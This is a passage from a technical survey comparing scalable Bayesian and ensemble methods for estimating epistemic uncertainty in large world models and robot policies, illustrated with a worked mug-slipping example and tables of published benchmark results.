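The Kronecker-factored form approximates a layer's block with a single Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. If $a_n$ is the layer's input for example $n$ and $g_n$ is the gradient at its output, the block is a sum of terms $(a_n a_n^\top) \otimes (g_n g_n^\top)$. The approximation replaces this sum with the Kronecker product of the average $a_n a_n^\top$ and the average $g_n g_n^\top$, up to a scale factor, so it needs only one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. In the experiments in *Laplace Redux*, diagonal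 forms performed significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Laplace approximation, along with ensembles, as hard to deploy on large pretrained models. The difficulty with the Laplace approximation is the Hessian, which is much less of a problem if most of the weights stay fixed.

### Variance over the last layer

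The cheapest option treats only the final linear layer as uncertain. The Jacobian is then just the vector of features from the trunk, $\phi(x)$, and linearisation is exact because the output really is linear in those weights. For a continuous outcome with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance is

$$\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x), \qquad \Sigma = \Big(\gamma I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

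Suppose the model predicts how many millimetres a mug slips from two features. The first is 1 if the mug has a handle, and the second is 1 if it is glazed. The training data are 100 lifts of glazed mugs with handles, so $\phi = (1,1)$ every time. They slip by 5 mm on average, with 1 mm of noise, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 3 mm ($\gamma = 1/9$). Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100.11 & 100 \\ 100 & 100.11 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.5025 & -4.4975 \\ -4.4975 & 4.5025 \end{pmatrix}.$$

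The large negative entries mean that the data determine the sum of the two weights but not how much each contributes.

| Mug | Features | Predicted slip | Standard deviation, full $\Sigma$ | Standard deviation, diagonal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, glazed | (1, 1) | 5.0 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.14 mm |
| Handle, unglazed | (1, 0) | 2.5 mm | 2.12 mm | 0.10 mm |
| Handle, glazed, new coating that the trunk ignores | (1, 1) | 5.0 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.14 mm |

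For the unglazed mug, the diagonal form understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 21. Feature collapse affects this method as it does epinets, so even with the full $\Sigma$, the mug with the new coating gets the same variance as the familiar one.

Uncertainty in the trunk could distinguish the two mugs. Suppose the first feature is $1 + vc$, where the trunk weight $v$ is zero and $c$ is 1 for the new coating and 0 for every mug in the training data. The two mugs still have identical features, but the derivative of the predicted slip with respect to $v$ is 2.5 for the coated mug and zero for the others. If $v$ has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data have not narrowed it, the coated mug's uncertainty rises from 0.1 mm to 2.5 mm. A last-layer method fixes $v$ and so gives it no variance. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) criticises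 common simplifications of the Hessian for giving exactly zero variance to the directions they discard, which makes the posterior overconfident.

The method needs very little compute. For the hypothetical world model with 10 billion parameters, one matrix $\Sigma$ can serve all outputs that have the same noise level. Computing the variances then takes about 9 billion operations per predicted image, less than 0.2% of the operations in one pass through the network.

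Developers commonly choose the prior precision that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Familiar data hardly constrain the effect of this precision on unfamiliar inputs, as with the scale of an epinet's prior network. In the mug example, lowering $\gamma$ from 1/9 to 1/900 raises the standard deviation for the unglazed mug from 2.1 to 21 mm but leaves it at 0.1 mm for the familiar kind.

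Searching for $\gamma$ also takes compute, because each candidate requires a new posterior. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σTransfer*, rescale the prior so that a value chosen on a small network also works for a wider one. They prove that the best value converges as width grows, for networks trained under a particular scaling scheme and some further conditions. In a test on public models, they chose $\gamma$ on a 1-billion-parameter model and reused it on a 7-billion-parameter one. The search was about 2.3 times faster in the median case, and the average log-loss over ten tasks rose by less than 0.0001. These results do not show that the resulting variance matches the errors on unfamiliar inputs.

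### Variational Bayesian last layers

Last-layer Laplace computes $\Sigma$ after training. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, make the mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$ of the final weights part of the training itself. For a continuous outcome, gradient ascent maximises

$$\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^N \Big[\log \mathcal{N}(y_n;\, \bar w^\top \phi_n,\, \sigma^2) - \frac{\phi_n^\top S \phi_n}{2\sigma^2}\Big] - \frac1N \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

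The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises variance on the training inputs. The KL divergence measures how far the learned Gaussian $q$ is from the prior $p$, and it keeps the variance large in directions where the data carry no information. The objective requires no random sampling, and the added computation grows with the square of the number of features.

Developers can train the layer together with the trunk or add it to a frozen trunk. With frozen features and the same prior and noise level, setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives exactly the Laplace formula for $\Sigma$. Joint training differs because the extra terms also influence which features the trunk learns.

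A linear layer is still limited when $\Sigma$ is part of training. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that its output distribution is always Gaussian, with no skew or heavy tails, and that a classifier built this way can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. A Gaussian output poorly describes a coating that either holds firmly or slips far.

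### Choosing a subnetwork

Another option is to treat a small set of weights from across the whole network as uncertain. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) trains the network normally, then selects these weights and computes a full Gaussian posterior over them, including all their correlations. The other weights keep their trained values.

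The ideal selection would stay as close as possible to the posterior over all weights. Daxberger and colleagues measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one ignores correlations during the selection, the squared distance is

$$W^2 \approx \sum_{d=1}^{D} \sigma_d^2\,(1 - m_d),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of weight $d$, and $m_d$ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 otherwise. The best choice is then simply the weights with the largest variances.

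For ResNet-18, the subnetwork contained 42,438 of the 11.2 million weights, or 0.38%. Its covariance matrix took 7.2 gigabytes, compared with about 500 terabytes for the whole network. The first selection method used diagonal Laplace variances and picked weights whose Jacobian was zero on every training example. These weights had kept their full prior variance only because they had no effect on the training predictions. The final method excludes them by estimating variances from the path of the weights during further training.

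That was sensible for their benchmarks, but the trunk weight $v$ in the mug example also has a zero gradient on every training example. The selection would therefore leave it out, even though only this weight distinguishes the new coating.

On artificially corrupted images, the subnetwork method assigned higher probability to the correct labels than a five-member ensemble, diagonal Laplace and three other methods at every level of corruption, although the ensemble classified more images correctly. The subnetwork method also beat the ensemble on rotated digits. Selecting the same number of weights at random worked substantially worse. On a regression problem small enough to compute the full matrix, the subnetwork preserved more of the full posterior's uncertainty between two clusters of data than the diagonal or last-layer forms did. This is direct evidence that the subnetwork approximates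 the full posterior more closely than they do, but the network had only 2,600 weights.

This is hard to scale up. In a network of 10 billion weights, 42,438 weights would be 0.0004% of the total. Linearised prediction also needs one backward pass per output, and the hypothetical world model has 262,144 outputs per image (1,024 numbers for each of 256 tokens). An operator could differentiate only the planner's predicted cost, which takes a single backward pass but gives no uncertainty for individual patches.

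### Do a few uncertain weights suffice?

All these methods use a posterior over a few weights as a substitute for the posterior over all of them. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, question whether the full posterior should be the standard.

Part of their case is a theorem. Under mild conditions, one can write any random outcome $Y$ given $x$ as a fixed function $\tilde f(\eta, x)$ of the input and Gaussian noise $\eta$. If $\tilde f$ is continuous, a sufficiently wide network can approximate it as closely as desired. For an $n$-dimensional outcome, $n$ random biases before the final layer are generally enough, and all other weights can be fixed. Networks with uncertainty only in the last layer generally can't do this for continuous outcomes, because their output is linear in the random weights.

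The theorem concerns the distribution of one outcome for one input. It guarantees that some network can give the unknown coating a 0.5 chance of slipping, but not that training will find that network or that ten lifts will either all slip or all hold.

Sharma and colleagues also re-examined the samples from the 512-chip Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment. Three chains agreed on the class of 90% of ordinary test images, but of fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Resampling a single chain gave agreement above 94%, so the differences arose because the chains had covered different parts of the posterior. They argue that if even this reference is unreliable on unfamiliar images, treating every weight as uncertain does not by itself make a method faithful to Bayes' rule.

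Sharma and colleagues compared full and partial versions of four inference methods on eight datasets and found no systematic advantage to making every weight uncertain. With a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, treating only the input and output layers as uncertain gave slightly better log-loss than treating every layer as uncertain, with 900 times fewer uncertain weights. Using only those two layers also beat a subnetwork selected by variance. But log-loss on single images is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty, and Sharma and colleagues state that their partial networks do not approximate the full posterior's predictions. Their results therefore give little support to a safety argument that relies on the full posterior.

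The main objection to Laplace methods, however many weights they include, is that the curvature at the bottom of one valley in the loss gives no information about other valleys. Suppose a weight of +1 (the coating grips) and a weight of −1 (it is slick) fit the data equally well, and each valley has a curvature of 100. A Gaussian around +1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the slick solution lies 20 standard deviations away and has practically no probability. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that train several full networks and so reach different solutions.

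*Laplace Redux* argues that a single valley may limit predictions less than expected, because the relation between weights and outputs is complex and one valley can contain varied functions. That may explain good average scores, but it doesn't guarantee that one of those functions represents the slick coating, and the Bayesian oracle needs every dangerous hypothesis to keep some probability. Developers can also fit a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble, but then they again have to train every member in full.

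### Comparisons with ensembles

Comparisons from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because they used small image classifiers. In 2021, *Laplace Redux* measured how well confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For a classifier of small photographs, an ensemble scored 94.0, last-layer Laplace 92.2 and the plain network 92.1. Last-layer Laplace reduced the average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76% to 69% but hardly improved the separation. It added almost no training or prediction time.

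Harrison and colleagues tested the learned version on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs. The last two columns show how well each method separated familiar images from pictures of house numbers and from photographs of other objects. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | House numbers | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.8% | 0.183 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
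| Last-layer Laplace | 96.3% | 0.133 | 0.965 | 0.898 |
| Variational last layer | 96.4% | 0.160 | 0.969 | 0.900 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 0.124 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

The last-layer methods did better on the obviously different images, and the ensemble did better on the similar ones, which are closer to the case of a familiar mug with an unfamiliar coating.

In a larger test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. Deep ensembles ranked third at detecting corrupted images, and last-layer Laplace ranked tenth. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including these two. Some correlation is unavoidable on this dataset, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this part at no more than 0.45 for a related way of splitting the uncertainty.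 An operator who used such estimates to decide which mugs to test first would often pick ones that are merely slippery.

More recent results are mixed. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) found that extending a Laplace approximation from one layer of a text-embedding model to several brought negligible gains and took much more computation. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet. When uncertainty was used to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next, a variational last layer performed nearly as well as the ensembles while using one network. However, total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for choosing images, so this result is only weak evidence about the quality of the epistemic estimates.

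*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable comparison at scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Dialameh and colleagues apply a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the second layer of every expert and keep only the main directions of each factor. With 10 directions per factor, the central calculation for each expert involves a 100 by 100 matrix. On multiple-choice questions, their version of DeepSeek-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters, had better calibration and log-loss than an ensemble of fine-tuned copies. The copies all started from the same pretrained model, so they probably differed less than separately trained networks would. Good calibration also means only that stated probabilities match observed frequencies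 on average.

### The largest models

The largest published applications of each form appear to be the following:

| Form | Model | Uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-selected subnetwork | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters | 42,438 |
| Laplace over one layer of each expert | DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion | Second layer of every expert |
| Last-layer Laplace | A public Transformer, 7 billion | Final layer |
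| Variational last layer | Features from OPT, a 175-billion-parameter language model | A small added classifier |

Laplace approximations over LoRA adapters, the small matrices trained during fine-tuning, also work on large language models. However, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even these approximations need further compression to fit in memory.

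The OPT experiment used the large model only to turn film reviews into feature vectors. Harrison and colleagues then trained a classifier on between 10 and 25,000 of these vectors. With few examples, it had much better log-loss and calibration than an ordinary small network. None of the models in the table predicts the effects of actions. In the two last-layer cases, all the weights in the trunk, which computes the features, have zero variance. Using the method on models of this size therefore shows that it is computationally feasible, but not that it captures what the trunk has failed to learn.

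## Low-rank posteriors and Bayesian adapters

The Laplace methods make a covariance matrix small enough to store by leaving out most of the weights or most of the correlations between them. A low-rank posterior instead lets many weights vary together along a limited number of directions. Developers can find these directions in the path the weights follow during training, or in the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model.

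### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed SWAG, which continues training a finished network at a constant, fairly high learning rate. The weights then keep moving around their valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom. At regular intervals, usually once per pass through the data, the algorithm takes a snapshot $\theta_i$ of all the weights and updates three records:

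1. the running mean of the snapshots, $\bar\theta$
2. the running mean of their squares, $\overline{\theta^2}$
3. the deviations $\theta_i - \bar\theta_i$ of the last $K$ snapshots, each from the running mean at that time, which form the columns of a matrix $\hat D$.

The posterior is a Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = \tfrac12\Big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{K-1}\hat D \hat D^\top\Big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2} - \bar\theta^2\big).$$

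The diagonal part lets each weight vary alone, and the low-rank part lets the weights vary together along at most $K$ directions. Both parts include each weight's own variance, hence the factor of one half. Drawing a sample takes two vectors of standard Gaussian noise, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with only $K$ entries:

$$\tilde\theta = \bar\theta + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2.$$

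For the hypothetical world model with 10 billion parameters and $K = 20$, the records are equivalent in size to 22 copies of the weights, or 440 GB at 16 bits, and can be stored outside the accelerator's memory. Each sample is a complete set of weights, so ten samples require ten passes through the network.

On image classifiers, SWAG assigned higher probability to the correct labels than dropout and a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation did. Maddox and colleagues also found that the posterior was close to Gaussian along SWAG's directions within one valley of the loss surface. However, they showed that deep networks violate the theoretical assumptions used to treat the path of training as a series of posterior samples.

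The training path can miss the directions that the data leave undetermined. In the Laplace example, 100 lifts of glazed mugs with handles determined the sum of two weights but not their difference, so an unglazed mug had an uncertainty of 2.12 mm. Every gradient in that example points along the sum, so further training moves both weights by the same amount. If each weight moves with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, SWAG's formula gives the unfamiliar, unglazed mug a smaller uncertainty (0.05 mm) than the familiar glazed one (0.09 mm).

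### Four ways to make an adapter uncertain

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model without changing its pretrained weights. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}.$$

The rank $r$ is often 8. For a $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter then has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model.

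Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes an adapter as usual, then uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over $A$ and $B$. Prediction requires a backward pass through the model. In the experiments of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, this pass needed more memory than an 80 GB accelerator has for a language model with 32 billion parameters, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time.

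BLoB, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning. Each entry of $A$ has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and $B$ has fixed values after training. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(A)}\big[\log p(D \mid A, B)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big),$$

where $q(A)$ is the learned distribution and the prior $p(A)$ has mean zero, which centres the full weights on $W_0$. As in a variational last layer, the KL term can preserve uncertainty about input features that the training data never used. But whatever the values of $A$, the adapter can change a layer's output only along the eight columns of $B$.

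*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation* (ScalaBL) treats far fewer parameters as random than BLoB does. It places a vector $s$ of length $r$ between the two LoRA matrices, $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and learns a Gaussian over $s$ alone. For a 32-billion-parameter model, ScalaBL adds 2,064 parameters to ordinary LoRA, compared with about 5.2 million for BLoB.

Training-free Bayesianization, or TFB, converts an existing adapter without retraining it. One complication is that many pairs of matrices give the same product. As Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, point out, $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, so equal noise in $A$ can have different effects on the same model. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, remove the ambiguity as follows:

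1. Decompose $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one and $d$ contains their strengths.
2. Replace the pair by $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^\top A$, which have the same product.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q / d_i$ to every entry in row $i$ of $A'$.
4. Search for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the log-loss on a set of familiar examples by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.3%.

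Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, but the resulting posterior is very restricted. Dividing by $d_i$ cancels the strengths in $B'$, so for a layer input $h$ the output noise has standard deviation $\sigma_q \lVert h \rVert$ along each direction in $U$. The layer therefore adds the same amount of noise for familiar and unfamiliar inputs with the same norm. Any difference between their final uncertainties must come from how later layers amplify the noise.

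For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Random weights | How the method sets their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG on the full matrix | 16,777,216 | Path of further training |
| Laplace-LoRA | 65,536 | Curvature after fine-tuning |
| BLoB | 32,768 | 32,768 learned standard deviations |
| TFB | 32,768 | One noise scale for the whole model |
| ScalaBL | 8 | 8 learned standard deviations |

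### Cost and accuracy on reasoning tests

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random but generate most of their variation from two small random matrices per layer. They measured the cost on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, relative to ordinary LoRA:

| Method | Training time | Training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 1.003 | 2.79 |
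| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.12 | 1.004 | 4.36 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The saving over the ensemble is in training. At prediction time, Bayesian-LoRA with four samples takes about as long as the ensemble, and the other two methods take longer. A developer could also avoid the memory use reported for the ensemble by training three adapters one after another on the same frozen model.

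Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on six sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Test | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Bayesian-LoRA | Calibration error, LoRA | Calibration error, Bayesian-LoRA | Log-loss, LoRA | Log-loss, Bayesian-LoRA |
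|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 68.0% | 70.9% | 30.8 | 4.9 | 2.75 | 0.79 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 73.7% | 74.3% | 24.9 | 3.0 | 2.43 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.9% | 68.9% | 26.1 | 9.2 | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2% | 85.9% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 77.7% | 81.6% | 9.8 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 85.8% | 86.1% | 7.4 | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

These large improvements may not reflect better epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number, adds no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Yet its calibration error on ARC-Challenge was half that of Bayesian-LoRA (4.6 against 9.2), and its log-loss was lower on both WinoGrande tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on small datasets makes a model overconfident everywhere, so any method that lowers its confidence will do well on these measures.

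Testing on unfamiliar questions is more informative. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and also tested it on college physics. Their method, DALorRA, randomly switches each of an adapter's eight components on or off with learned probabilities.

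| Method | Calibration error, OpenBookQA | Log-loss, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, physics | Calibration error, physics | Log-loss, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 0.61 | 42.4% | 38.4 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble | 8.2 | 0.45 | 44.4% | 26.8 | 1.50 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 8.9 | 0.94 | 46.2% | 13.2 | 1.28 |
| BLoB | 3.4 | 0.38 | 47.0% | 12.3 | 1.28 |
| TFB | 4.5 | 0.36 | 46.6% | 16.3 | 1.26 |
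| DALorRA | 3.1 | 0.36 | 47.2% | 15.5 | 1.25 |

The Bayesian methods were much better calibrated than the ensemble on physics. But even the best method did only slightly better than giving each of the four possible answers a probability of 25%, which would have scored a log-loss of 1.39. Its calibration error also rose from 3 points on familiar questions to 15 on unfamiliar ones, so a safety margin set on the familiar questions would have been much too small.

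The advantage over ensembles may also shrink with scale. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation*, BLoB had a lower log-loss than a three-member ensemble on all six tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the ensemble had the lower log-loss on four of the six. Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model. It reduced the log-loss from 1.10 to 0.72 without losing accuracy, but that test did not include an ensemble.

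### What the adapter posterior leaves out

The "deep ensemble" in these comparisons is a set of adapters fine-tuned independently on one pretrained model. Wang and colleagues used three adapters in the BLoB experiments, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation* also used three. All members share the same frozen weights, so beating this baseline does not show that a method would beat an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

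The BLoB version has a further weakness, because it averages the members' scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose two members give "the mug holds" a score of 6 and the third gives it −6. Averaging the scores produces a probability of 0.88, while the usual procedure of averaging the probabilities produces 0.67, which preserves more of the disagreement.

The Bayesian adapters share the ensemble's main limitation. Doyle and colleagues state it openly for their own method, in which all randomness stays in the adapter and the pretrained network remains deterministic. If $f$ is the predicted chance that a mug holds, its epistemic variance has two parts:

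$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid W_0)\big]}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid W_0]\big)}_{\text{pretraining}}.$$

An adapter posterior estimates the fine-tuning part for a single $W_0$ and sets the pretraining part to zero. Suppose a developer could pretrain a video generator many times, and half the runs led to a predicted probability of 0.95 for the unknown coating and the other half to 0.05. If adapter uncertainty adds a standard deviation of 0.05 within each run, the total standard deviation is about 0.45. The adapter posterior gives only 0.05, a ninth of the total, and drawing more samples from it does not correct the error.

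How much uncertainty an adapter posterior covers depends on where the world model learned the relevant fact. A general video generator is first trained on the robot's commands during fine-tuning, so an adapter posterior can cover much of the uncertainty about how a command moves the gripper. But the model's predictions about glossy surfaces, spilled liquids and people come largely from pretraining. A Bayesian oracle that samples only adapters would miss a dangerous hypothesis about any of these if neither the pretrained weights nor any plausible adapter represents it.

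### Low-rank perturbations of robot policies

Work from June 2026 brings the idea closer to the robot arm. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add random low-rank noise to large robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each selected weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, they use

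$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, A^{(k)} \big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top,$$

where the entries of $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are standard Gaussian noise and the rank is 64. The original policy and four perturbed copies receive the same image, and the variance of their proposed movements is the warning signal. Each copy keeps its noise for the whole attempt. The robot executes only the original policy's movements.

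Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 simulated attempts at tasks with changed positions, surroundings or objects. The signal separated failures from successes with a score of 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. Sampling several movements from the unchanged policy, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, scored 0.814 and did worse in all 12 groups of tasks. This is good evidence that varying the weights adds information that sampling movements alone does not provide.

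On a real arm, the policy was fine-tuned to pick up a green cup and tested on a black one. It failed in 20 of 50 attempts. The perturbation method scored 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector that only measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are.

The noise does not come from a posterior fitted to the training data, and its strength $\sigma$ needs tuning for each model. The best value was 0.6 for one policy in simulation, 0.05 for another and 0.1 on the real arm. In a tuning test with 10 failures on the real arm, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the score from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Tuning $\sigma$ this way requires some recorded failures, and the resulting variance can rank situations by risk but cannot bound the size of an error.

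None of these papers on SWAG, adapters or perturbations tests an action-conditioned world model. The methods would suit a world model built on a video generator, because ten sampled adapters take little memory compared with the frozen network they share. Planning would still be slow. With ten adapter samples per rollout, each decision in the earlier 10-billion-parameter example would take more than an hour and a half instead of 10 minutes.

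## Ensembles that share a trunk or a training history

The members of a deep ensemble share only their architecture and training data, while models made by fine-tuning LoRA adapters on one pretrained model share almost all their weights. Researchers have proposed several designs between these extremes. The more the members share, the less compute or memory the ensemble needs, but the more likely they are to all make the same mistakes, which add nothing to the spread of their predictions.

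### Several heads on one trunk

The design that needs the least compute and memory is one trunk trained with several heads, each with its own random initial weights. In the hypothetical world model with 10 billion parameters, a linear head that turns 4,096 features into 1,024 numbers has about 4.2 million weights. Four extra heads add 17 million, less than 0.2% of the total, and the trunk still runs once per prediction.

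Unfortunately, such heads tend to agree. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, trained image classifiers this way and found that the heads' predictions were nearly identical on all test images. The reason is easiest to see with a fixed trunk. A linear head that minimises log-loss or squared error plus a penalty on large weights then has a single best setting, and every head converges to it from any starting point. The heads of the Gemma reward model stay different partly because each has a fixed random prior network, as in an epinet.

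Separating the members earlier in the network helps somewhat. In TreeNet, an older design that Havasi and colleagues also tested, the members share the first layers and have their own later ones. The members' predictions differed more than those of plain heads but were still strongly correlated. If each of five members had its own version of the last third of the 10-billion-parameter model, the ensemble would need about 23 billion parameters.

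### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each member its own version of every weight matrix without storing those versions in full. Member $i$ has two vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the matrix

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_i x = r_i \circ \big(W (s_i \circ x)\big),$$

where $W$ is the shared matrix and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The member rescales its inputs, applies the shared matrix and rescales the outputs. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $k$ members need $mn + k(m+n)$ parameters. With 4,096 rows and columns, five members add 40,960 numbers to 16.8 million, or 0.24%.

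The name comes from running all members together in one batch. This takes little extra time on an accelerator with spare capacity, but the number of multiplications still grows with the number of members. A planner that already fills the hardware with 9,000 rollouts would take about five times as long.

Rescaling also limits how the members can differ. Suppose a layer computes friction and reflected light from two inputs, gloss and texture. A member can reverse the effect of gloss on both outputs, or the effect of both inputs on friction. It cannot reverse the effect of gloss on friction alone, because no choice of the four scaling factors changes the sign of one weight and leaves the other three unchanged. Members therefore can't disagree only about whether a glossy coating is slick or rubbery, unless other layers compensate. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a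 Single Model?*, prove more generally that the weight combinations available to BatchEnsemble have measure zero among those available to a deep ensemble.

The published results disagree about how much this matters. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.3% for a single network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble thus achieved about three quarters of the gain. Zamyatin and colleagues instead measured how much the members' predicted probabilities differed, using classifiers for a similar set with 10 classes:

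| Method | Familiar images | Corrupted images | House numbers (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Dropout during prediction | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's spread was about 20 to 30 times too small, and it detected the house numbers no better than a single network did. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost identical. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference from the original results to scale, because Wen and colleagues trained wider networks for up to five times as long. Those networks were more accurate, but that does not show that their spread was larger. Wen and colleagues measured disagreement between members and found it comparable to that of separate networks only when training data were scarce.

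Results are even worse on transformers, the architecture of most large world models. *LoRA-Ensemble* reports that a 16-member BatchEnsemble correctly classified 68.8% of the images in the 100-class set, compared with 76.6% for a single ordinary network.

### Several subnetworks in one network

Havasi and colleagues propose a different way to fit several members into one network, called MIMO (multi-input multi-output). During training, a network with three members receives three unrelated images at once, and each of its three heads learns to classify one of them. The other two images don't help with that task, so each head learns to ignore them and the network divides into three nearly independent paths. To make a prediction, the operator supplies the same image three times and gets three answers from one pass.

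In their experiments, almost every unit in the network responded to only one of the inputs, and the members' predictions differed as much as those of separately trained networks. The extra input and output weights added only 0.03% to the size of a classifier with 36 million parameters.

But the members have to divide the network's capacity between them. Havasi and colleagues argue that a network has room for three or four, since developers can typically remove 70% to 80% of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) also reports that three or four is usually best. It notes that giving the heads the same image in some training steps lets them share features, which improves the predictions but makes the members more alike.

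This limit matters for robots. If five members divided 10 billion parameters equally, each would have 2 billion, and RoboJEPA models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters often dropped objects.

### Branching late from one training run

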